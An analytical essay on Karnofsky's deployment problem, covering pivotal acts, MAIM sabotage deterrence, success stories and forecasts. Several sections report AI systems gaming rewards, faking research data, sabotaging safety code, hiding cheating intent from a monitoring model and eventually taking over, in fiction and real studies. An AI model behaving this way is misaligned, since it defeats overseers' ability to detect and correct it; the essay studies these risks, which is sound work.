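Karnofsky therefore wanted the people who approach officials to know how those officials are likely to react, preferably from years of working with them, and to have worked out beforehand what to ask for. He thought people could prepare the details of drastic policies without yet advocating them, so that a frightened government would have a plan other than racing.

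Governments could use advanced AI to find and suppress dangerous projects, for example through better surveillance or weapons. Karnofsky hopes they would use only AI systems that are very likely to be safe.

#### Stopping the wrong project

Governments could also attack a safe project. Suppose IAIA monitors 20 projects, one of which is dangerous, and its test catches a dangerous project 90% of the time but wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time. On average it will flag 0.9 dangerous projects and 1.9 safe ones, so only about 32% of the projects it flags will be dangerous, which may be enough to justify an audit but not an air strike.

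*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the idea of using more expensive but more reliable secondary checks only after a first alarm. If the two checks made mistakes independently, 81% of the projects that failed both would be dangerous, even if the second check was no better than the first. But IAIA would then miss 19% of dangerous projects instead of 10%. The mistakes might also not be independent, since a system that had learned to hide its goals could fool both checks in the same way.

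### Pivotal acts

Some people expect that the first developer will have to end the danger on its own, through what they call a pivotal act. According to *Pivotal act*, on the alignment reference site Arbital, the site originally used the term for actions that would make a large positive difference a billion years later. People now mostly use it for an event that decisively secures a good outcome or makes one much more likely.

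The act doesn't have to be violent. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI makes digital copies of 50 human researchers and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal, so that they can work on alignment without hurrying. They would do 500,000 researcher-years of work in one year. Arbital counts a world government that closely monitored dangerous technology as only a borderline case, so even IAIA at its most powerful might not qualify.

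The best-known argument for a forceful act comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that if powerful developers agreed not to build a dangerous system, they would only delay disaster unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. He supposes that two years after the leader becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

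Yudkowsky concludes that the leader must use its system to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't advocate this, and means it only as a slight overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be. He thinks no weak, safe system could do enough, because if a modest act would solve the problem, people would already have done it without AI. In his view, the developer must therefore align a system strong enough to be extremely dangerous.

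That last argument is hasty. Some measures are beyond people today because they take too much work, and a moderately capable AI could do that work. Project Glasswing found far more software flaws in a few months than its partners had been finding without it. As Yudkowsky would point out, fixing them doesn't stop a careless laboratory from building something worse a year later. But many modest measures together might delay that laboratory long enough for a government to act.

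### Critch's case against planning one

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, accepts that unaligned AI could cause human extinction and that somebody will probably build it if the world lets every project continue. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he denies that the first developer should therefore plan to shut down the others by force. Well before a company has a system powerful enough for a pivotal act, it can show outsiders what its systems can do, and influential people who see this may help to regulate AI.

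Critch thinks even having such a plan does harm. The company must hire people willing to sabotage others, and these employees are likely to distrust their partners and, as the company grows, one another. Competitors hear of the plan from former employees, fear for their property and even their safety, and hurry to develop advanced AI first. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, this would increase the enmity between teams and make the race more dangerous.

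Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable computers in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse. He objects only to AI companies planning to build them.

One commenter replied that people who favour pivotal acts are much more pessimistic about persuading institutions such as the United Nations, not making a mistake in logic, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another said that a group with less political ability needs more technical ability, and vice versa. This seems the better view. Political conditions have improved since 2022, now that the heads of several leading companies have backed a slowdown. Whether governments would act together on misalignment is still unknown.

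Two months later, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) offered an alternative. Critch described an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet is much more secure and a network of pulse devices disables any computers that appear to be running rogue AI. Building all this would be a pivotal act if one company did it, but what he calls a pivotal process if many states and companies each built part of it under their own laws. He thought a process would be safer because the world would change piece by piece, and easier because nobody would see one group trying to take charge.

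Yudkowsky objected in the comments that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. Other readers asked what would happen after a false alarm, or if the rogue AI seemed to be in Russia or China. One suspected that any detector complicated enough to recognise rogue AI would also be hackable.

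These are good questions, and spreading the work among many institutions doesn't answer them. An electromagnetic pulse is still an attack even if ten governments approve it. But broad approval affects how everybody else behaves in the years before any attack, because a rival has much less reason to race against a public agreement it helped write than against a company's secret plan. Critch's main complaint was about those years.

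### Why Karnofsky avoids the term

People often discuss the deployment problem in terms of pivotal acts, but Karnofsky prefers not to. He thinks things could go well without any single identifiable act that made the difference. He looks for measures that help a little if they succeed a little, and that are useful even if the others fail. Better security at one laboratory, a voluntary standard with loopholes and a cheaper alignment method might together let careful developers outnumber and slow down careless ones.

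Thinking in terms of pivotal acts would make each of these measures look worthless, since none could end the danger alone. It may also encourage a leader to take a desperate gamble when a series of smaller steps was available. But Yudkowsky's test is a useful check on optimism. A plan with twenty helpful measures can still leave one reckless project free to continue, so it is fair to ask which measure would stop it.

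Karnofsky's answer is the drastic measures, some of which would be as forceful as a pivotal act. For example, governments might use Magma's system to find and disable every dangerous data centre. Unlike with a pivotal act, a government would make the decision, ideally on the advice of a neutral agency, and Magma would only help.

### How a rival state might respond

Other countries will have their own view of Magma, though so far they have mostly appeared as places where careless developers might be working. Suppose a government is more than 75% sure that a rival country will be able to deploy very advanced AI within two years, and fears the result. It could accept this, try to reach an agreement first, or threaten to stop the deployment.

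Great powers sometimes accept large shifts in power without going to war. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union later collapsed without a major war. But the political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would threaten sabotage, and that any state that tried to use AI to gain a monopoly on power would face retaliation. This could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

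Everyone is in danger if the leader loses control of its system, but a leader that keeps control may be able to dominate its rivals. A government that believed this would want to stop Magma's project even if it was sure that better alignment had made the system safe.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. They say a well-maintained threat of attack could prevent both reckless projects and war. They contrast this deterrence with plans to seize a monopoly through superintelligence and with the kind of pivotal act Yudkowsky describes. They argue that a company seriously preparing to burn the world's GPUs would invite other states to destroy the company's GPUs first.

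### Could Magma use its lead in peace?

If they are right, Magma's lead is less secure than Karnofsky assumed. Suppose Magma is nine months ahead and each successful attack sets it back four months. Two attacks would leave it one month ahead, and a third would put it behind.

Sabotage also weakens the case for waiting. In the earlier worked example, an attack that destroyed four months of safety work would leave Magma with a risk of about 4% at month 12 instead of 2.5%. Fearing another attack, Magma might deploy early, which is what the threat of sabotage was supposed to prevent.

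If every leading project were equally vulnerable, none could count on winning, which might give each government a reason to accept a slower pace. Hendrycks and colleagues hope for roughly this. They imagine a period of prosperity and calmer relations, followed by a slow, jointly supervised attempt to have AI improve itself, with little tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits.

There are several reasons to doubt that the threat would work so neatly:

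- **Rivals may not know when to act.** The United States was surprised by how soon the Soviet Union had a nuclear bomb, and later overestimated how many missiles it had. AI is harder to judge from outside, since even METR struggled to interpret Anthropic's internal data.
- **There may be no clear line to cross.** Hendrycks and colleagues suggest watching for specific abilities, including fully autonomous AI research. But developers are automating research gradually, so a rival would have to pick a moment in a long series of small steps.
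- **Sabotage usually only causes delay.** A cyberattack by the United States and Israel destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges, but Iran continued to enrich uranium. An attack on a data centre would not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere.
- **The victim may hit back.** Both sides could have nuclear weapons, and neither could be sure how the other would interpret an attack on its most valuable technology.

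These doubts are more about whether sabotage would succeed than whether anyone would try it. A frightened government might well attack too early or attack the wrong site. Magma should therefore plan for interference even if it thinks MAIM is a poor way to keep the peace.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. Karnofsky wants Magma to have extremely strong security, but a rival that can't see what Magma is doing may assume the worst. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether tight security could do harm for this reason. Magma could perhaps reassure rivals by letting inspectors see how many chips it was using and roughly what for, while still guarding its weights and methods. But an inspection thorough enough to be reassuring might also reveal information that would help a saboteur.

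### Agreeing before deployment

An agreement before deployment may be the least bad option for both sides. It would specify how Magma must show that its system is aligned, which nearly everybody has an interest in. It would also specify what Magma and its government may use the system for, which the rival may care about more than Magma expects.

The rival would also need a reason to believe the promises. Its inspectors could check that the training data didn't include thousands of simulated war games, or get advance notice of large training runs. Nuclear weapons have locks that require a code from someone other than the crew. The two countries could adapt this idea so that each needed the other's permission to use its own largest data centres for certain purposes. Nobody has shown that such checks would be good enough, and a country months from winning would have a strong incentive to stop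 cooperating.

### Phase 3 and the future of governments

Phase 3 begins when misaligned AI is no longer a serious threat anywhere. Many people and governments probably have powerful, obedient systems by then, and some may use them to seize power or impose their values permanently.

Karnofsky's general aim is a world where advanced technology is safe and widely available, and where, by default, the same governments rule the same people as before. He thought improving on those governments was a job for the whole world, not for Magma or its AI. He chose this aim partly because people who disagree about the ideal future could still accept it.

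He makes an exception if several parties are making credible attempts to dominate the world permanently. A company like Magma might then help a "beneficial coalition" win and press it to govern well. IAIA, if its mandate allowed it, might instead try to broker a compromise in which different parties governed different parts of the world.

The exception is hard to dismiss, because if somebody is going to win, a company that refuses to take sides may be helping the worst contender. But Karnofsky gives no test for which coalition is beneficial, and Magma's judgement could be biased in the same way he warns about when a developer compares its own system with others'. Magma would probably favour its home country, its investors or politicians who had treated it well, and voters in other countries would have no say in the choice.

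It could also do harm long before Phase 3. If a foreign government learned that Magma might one day help a coalition rule the world, it would have the motive for sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Critch's point about intentions applies here too, since rivals will react to what Magma seems willing to do. Magma could promise to act only with the approval of IAIA or its own elected government, but requiring that government's approval would not reassure anyone if it was one of the contenders.

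A compromise that guaranteed each government its territory could make some of the worst governments permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and workers, who could refuse to obey, but a dictator with enough obedient AI systems might not need them.

Karnofsky's advice is milder if nobody is trying to dominate the world. He wants developers to create technologies that give people more options, hoping that this will lead to moral progress, as it arguably has in the past. He also wants them to try to give an advantage to governments that are relatively good for the world. This still means taking sides, but it leaves much more room to correct a mistake.

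Some researchers would leave such questions until AI can help answer them. Rival states may not allow that, because they will want to know what Magma's system is for before anyone switches it on. Medical research and clean energy would be easy to agree on. Preventing global catastrophes, the use that matters most to Magma, would be among the hardest for a rival to accept, because it could involve monitoring other countries' laboratories and interfering with their armed forces.

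## How much depends on the leader choosing well?

Karnofsky's plan works only if Magma makes a long series of good decisions, some of them against its commercial interest. He also wrote four stories about how transformative AI might arrive, though he didn't expect any of them to come true. One ends in catastrophe and three end well, including "Success without dignity", in which nobody does anything especially wise.

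### A world that fixes what it can see

The failure story on Cold Takes starts with early AI customer service systems that give false information about products, explain how to do illegal things or insult people. Companies deliberately provoke this behaviour and train the systems out of it. Complaints become rare, and some observers conclude that the market has solved the safety problem, since nobody can sell an unsafe product.

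Later, AI systems do research almost unaided. Some fake the data behind a supposed improvement to an algorithm, and people use the algorithm for a while before finding out it doesn't work. Others, told to make money, break into bank accounts. The companies respond as before, and the incidents become rare again. But training can punish a theft only if somebody discovers it, which may be long afterwards. Systems therefore learn to plan further ahead, and stealing is safest for them once people can no longer punish anyone.

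Karnofsky includes an argument between two people about building a model ten times larger than any before it. One points to a chart showing that incidents become rarer as models grow, and expects a big enough model to cause essentially none. The other replies that the chart would look the same if models were getting better at avoiding detection. The company goes ahead because a less careful rival would. It also turns down smaller requests for tighter security and a bigger safety budget.

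The signs then become much harder to dismiss. AI systems at a bank disable its security so that another can rob it. Researchers can partly read what goes on inside a model, and often find hints that it aims to gain as much power as it can get away with. People dispute these readings. By the time anyone has diagnosed a fault, developers have greatly improved the system responsible, and eventually AI systems run everything.

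One reader thought developers could prevent much of this by building in fixed limits. If the AI proposed an algorithm and a separate, ordinary program tested it, the AI could not fake the results. Karnofsky saw hope in such measures but expected developers to be constantly tempted to skip them, because it is quicker to tell a general-purpose system what you want and give it a computer. Anthropic gave in to a similar temptation when it released the more usable version of Mythos 5.

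### Stories in which somebody chooses well

In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky describes two of his success stories, one in which AI becomes extremely powerful very fast and one in which the change is more gradual. Each relies on one or two organisations doing an excellent job. The organisations are a leading AI company and a body that sets standards and monitors developers, much like Magma and IAIA.

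Much depends on what Magma does first with its powerful systems. It could have them make later systems safe or look for coming dangers, or it could have them design faster algorithms or earn money. Karnofsky thought a few months of automated work might equal thousands of years of human research on alignment. For example, if Magma had 20,000 copies working on safety, each as productive as one human researcher, it would get 5,000 researcher-years of safety work in three months. With the same lead but only 5% of the copies on safety, it would get 250. Both figures overstate the work done, since some research has to happen in sequence.

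A gradual takeoff gives a monitoring body more time to act, but it also requires the leader to keep choosing well. If the leader, Magma, faced ten crucial decisions and had an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it would get all ten right only about 35% of the time. A sudden takeoff might involve fewer decisions but leave less chance to correct a bad one.

Another reader worried that every company would cast itself as the careful leader and use that to justify going faster, and asked how such a company would know when to stop. Karnofsky shared the concern. He thought people who constantly considered the risks should in theory be able to decide when to stop, but that in practice a pause would need a lot of preparation, including agreed safety standards.

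*AI 2027* shows how much could depend on one decision. In the "race" ending, the same committee sees the same evidence against Agent-4 but votes to continue, and the company makes limited fixes. The warning signs disappear, and the AI later kills almost everyone.

The same group has since written a success story with different heroes. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the central event is that the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly. A hypothetical wise president proposes this after several alarming advances show that the US can't control the situation while the race continues. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, considers the story a proposal and not a prediction. The agreement would replace the race with about a decade of slower, more open development.

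| Story | Who chooses well | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Stumbling into catastrophe | Nobody with enough influence | Developers remove visible faults, and misaligned AI takes over |
| Karnofsky's two success stories | A leading company and a monitoring body | They use the lead to make later systems safe and contain dangerous ones |
| Success without dignity | Nobody in particular | Early systems turn out safe enough to help with later ones |
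| *AI 2027*, race ending | Nobody with enough votes | The company trains away the warning signs, and AI kills almost everyone |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | A small majority of one committee | The company replaces its misaligned system, with government help |
| Plan A | The American and Chinese governments | Both countries slow down under shared rules |

Plan A depends less on any one company, but it requires two rival governments to choose well at about the same time. A careful leader could still help by giving them convincing evidence of danger.

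### How people might succeed by luck

In "Success without dignity", Karnofsky supposed that the community working on catastrophic risks from misaligned AI would hardly grow and that its research would produce no great surprises. He still gave humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover. He expected society to handle the problem badly, with fallible safety methods, rules that companies could evade and some reckless people even at the best laboratories, but these flaws would not guarantee a takeover.

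The first piece of luck would be that AI systems of roughly human ability are easy to align. A model learns many human concepts from text, possibly including the ordinary idea of doing what a supervisor hopes for, and a little training might be enough to make it act on that idea. Fooling supervisors might be too difficult to be worthwhile, especially if the company ran basic checks. Karnofsky thought easy alignment was more likely if judges rewarded the right things and approved each step of the work, not only the final result.

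Magma could also get by for a while with a less comfortable kind of luck, in which its AI systems want to take over but cooperate because they are too weak to succeed. In the same interview, however, Karnofsky argued that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. Magma would need to run a huge number of copies to get thousands of years of research done, and running that many might remove the weakness that had kept them cooperative.

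People would then need some luck with deployment. Karnofsky suggested that one big success by the new AI workforce, whether in alignment, computer security or showing governments the danger, might be enough to keep misaligned systems rare.

Karnofsky said he wasn't an AI expert and had taken much of this picture from Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman and others. The picture supports his modest claim that success by luck is possible, but it gives much less support to any particular probability. He didn't derive the 10% from separate estimates.

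### Three reasons the luck might run out

Karnofsky considered three objections plausible and put the probability of each below 50%. The first is that AI might become far more capable than its supervisors so quickly that nobody gets a useful period with human-level systems. The months between human-level AI and far more capable AI might mainly bring more copies, or each copy might become much smarter, which would be more dangerous and make alignment harder. He thought much smarter copies were the more likely outcome, but that it was hard to say.

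*Foom & Doom 1* makes a strong version of this objection. It argues that researchers have yet to discover a fairly simple core of intelligence, and cites the human brain as proof that it exists. A new kind of AI built on this core would emerge suddenly, before the world was ready, and would be far more powerful and efficient than its predecessors. The steady improvement of today's models is only weak evidence against this, because the argument is about a different kind of AI.

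*The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 introduction to the danger of extinction from AI, prompted a related dispute. A defender suggested that once AI can compete with professionals at a task, people usually fall behind within a handful of years. A critic replied that even a few years would matter a great deal, because human-level systems would be available to help when developers built superhuman ones. The critic seems right that this would change the problem, though the human-level systems would help only if people could trust them.

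The second objection is that even human-level ability might be hard to get without dangerous aims. Nate Soares of MIRI argued in a discussion with Karnofsky that to do research that really advances alignment, an AI would have to notice obstacles and find ways round them. He expected training for this to produce a general habit of acquiring useful things, such as resources and freedom from interference, much more readily than a lasting willingness to accept correction. If so, an AI good enough to do Magma's alignment research would already be too dangerous to use for it.

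Karnofsky accepted that this could happen, but thought it much less likely than Soares did. He could imagine becoming about 70% confident of Soares's view after a lot more thought, but he doubted that most people had grounds for near-certainty. The disagreement is hard to settle by studying weaker systems, because Soares's argument is about research that is too hard for them. If Soares is right, good decisions by Magma would matter mainly if they led it to stop or to find a quite different method.

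The last objection is that a few misaligned systems might defeat many aligned ones because attack is easier than defence, as Byrnes has argued.

Three objections that are each unlikely can still be a serious problem together. Suppose they are independent, each has a 40% chance of being right, and any one would be fatal if right. The chance that all three are wrong is then 0.6³, or about 22%. At 50% each, it is 12.5%, so Karnofsky's 10% is compatible with taking the objections very seriously. The objections probably aren't independent, since a sudden jump in ability would also make attack easier. If they tend to be right or wrong together, the chance that all three are wrong is higher, though other things could still go wrong.

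### Yudkowsky's case for near-certain failure

Karnofsky's title is a reply to "Death with Dignity", which Yudkowsky published in April 2022. Yudkowsky thought humanity's chance of survival was close to zero, and suggested that people aim to die with slightly more dignity. He defined dignity as humanity's log odds of survival, so doubling the odds adds one bit of dignity. His point was partly emotional, in that people could still do worthwhile work without having to believe it would probably succeed.

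The definition also shows why Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagree about ordinary improvements. One bit raises a 0.1% chance of survival to about 0.2%, but it raises a 25% chance to 40% and a 50% chance to 67%. Karnofsky thinks humanity's chance is somewhere in the middle, where each improvement in security or testing could matter a great deal. If Yudkowsky is right that the chance is very low, the same improvement would achieve almost nothing by itself.

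Yudkowsky didn't think a careful leader would change the outcome much. In his example, researchers warn a company that its model may be planning to deceive people. The managers carry on because the evidence is uncertain, nobody knows how to build a model that wouldn't deceive people, and other companies are close behind. If DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world perhaps a year later.

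He also expected surprises to make things harder more often than easier. When engineers misunderstand a rocket, it usually explodes rather than reaching its target on half the fuel. This is a good reason to distrust a complicated plan that needs everything to go right. It is a weaker reason to doubt that alignment could be easy at first, because that wouldn't depend on a complicated plan.

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, asked Karnofsky whether people should act as if the hopeful view were true, since their actions would make little difference otherwise. Karnofsky thought this was reasonable if the odds were even, but found the argument a little suspicious. Yudkowsky had warned that people who reason this way rarely stop at one convenient assumption. If someone's plan relies on four, each with a 50% chance of being true, there is only about a 6% chance that all of them are true.

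### Two forecasts for Magma

Eli Lifland and Charlotte Siegmann, who extended Karnofsky's alignment analysis, estimated Magma's chance of avoiding a catastrophe caused by AI. Lifland gave 25% and Siegmann gave 56%. They said that after a few months of full-time thought, their estimates might end up in the range of 10–50% for Lifland and 42–78% for Siegmann. Both assumed that Magma was careful and had at least six months, so the figures don't apply to AI development in general.

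Lifland was more than 95% confident that Magma would eventually need an AI whose values were good enough for people to hand it control of the future. He gave a 10% chance to getting there through an unforeseen theoretical insight and 5% to each of three other routes: basic theory about how agents reason; a combination of imperfect methods, such as debate and adversarial training, that happened to work; and AI systems helping researchers find a model's representation of human values and redirect the model towards it.

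Siegmann assumed for simplicity that it would be enough for AI systems to do what people intended. She put the chance that this would happen by default, without months of extra work, at 10–60%. If it didn't, she gave Magma a 50% chance of having advanced AI assistants. With them, its chance of avoiding catastrophe would be 50–90%, and without them it would be 10%. Using the middle of each range, the total is

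0.35 + 0.65 × (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.61.

Siegmann's figure is lower, probably because she used Guesstimate, a spreadsheet that calculates with ranges. Guesstimate normally treats a range between two positive numbers as the middle 90% of a lognormal distribution, which gives more weight to the lower values. The average chance of alignment by default is then about 28% instead of 35%, and the average chance of success with assistants is about 68% instead of 70%. These averages give 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.39, or about 56%.

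Half of Siegmann's 56% therefore comes from cases where alignment is easy and succeeds whatever Magma does. The other half comes from Magma's efforts and depends heavily on the assistants. Magma's overall chance of success is about 77% with them and a little over a third without them. Lifland's forecast doesn't include success by default, partly because he set a higher standard for success. Because the two forecasts measure somewhat different things, the gap between them exaggerates how much the researchers disagree about Magma's prospects.

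### What if half the field left?

Lifland and Siegmann also estimated how much risk would rise if half the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent, disappeared. Lifland's answer was 3% (range 0.5–10%) and Siegmann's was 0.4% (0.1–2%). They divided the increase in risk by the chance of success, so these figures are the share of humanity's chance of success that would be lost, although they called it a relative increase in risk. In their example, a rise in risk from 20% to 25% counts as 5/80, or 6.25%.

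If the figures applied to Magma, Lifland's 25% would fall to about 24.3%, and Siegmann's 56% to about 55.8%. These changes are small, but if a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, they correspond to about 60 million and 18 million fewer expected deaths.

Lifland thought success depended mostly on how hard alignment turned out to be, which nobody controls. He raised his estimate slightly while working on the analysis, because he came to think a lot of effort in the final period could be important. Siegmann thought the risk was probably hard to reduce, and that the number of people working on it was either far too small or far too large for a change to matter much.

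The leader's choices may still matter a lot despite these low figures. Even if half the researchers left, the same people could still run the leading company, and one executive could reassign most of its computing power or decide to deploy a dangerous system. If AI does most of the safety research, decisions about how to use the AI will matter more, though the number of human researchers may matter less.

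The estimates also date from a time when the field had less practical work to offer. By 2025, according to Wiblin, Karnofsky thought there was plenty of concrete safety work ready to start. 80,000 Hours' examples include building deceptive models to study, stopping anyone from training secret loyalties into a model, and training AI systems to do alignment research. Having more useful work available should make an additional worker more valuable, but it is not evidence that the work will prevent a catastrophe.

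### How developers train models now

In 2023 Karnofsky took some comfort from how developers trained their most capable models. They used a great deal of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and only a tiny amount of reinforcement learning. Pretraining would give a model human concepts, and with so little reinforcement learning, developers had a good chance of making the rewards accurate. Training a model on the results of long tasks was also awkward at the time. He guessed that developers would do more such training, but he wasn't sure.

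In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a version of its R1 model by reinforcement learning alone after pretraining, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. DeepSeek later said that turning its base model into R1 cost $294,000, about 5% of the cost of the base model. In July 2025, xAI said it had used about as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining.

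Developers now also train models on whole programming jobs, in which the model edits files and runs commands. They have disclosed less about the balance in their 2026 models, but Anthropic's heavy use of simulated environments in training suggests the same conclusion.

This makes the picture much less reassuring. Models still start with human concepts from pretraining, but they now get many more opportunities to earn rewards by cheating. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. When asked, the model said this wasn't what its users wanted, so it had the concept Karnofsky hoped for but didn't reliably act on it.

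OpenAI researchers reproduced part of the failure story in March 2025. While training a model, they used a second model to read its reasoning and penalised the first for thoughts that revealed an intention to cheat. The first model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. The researchers advised developers not to apply strong pressure of this kind. It makes a model appear to behave better, but developers lose a useful way to detect misconduct.

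In November 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment in which researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. In one test it tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some longer tasks.

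The experiment also supports some of Karnofsky's optimism. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This took only a simple change to the instructions and no deep new theory. It isn't clear whether it would work on a system capable enough to plan around its training.

Karnofsky had allowed for more training of this kind and still thought models might lack ambitious goals of their own, so the change doesn't refute his 10%. But it makes success by luck less likely and gives the leader more to get right. In 2023 a developer could avoid rewarding much bad behaviour because it did so little reinforcement learning. Now it has to find the flaws in thousands of training tasks before its models exploit them, and when it misses one, it has to resist training away the evidence.
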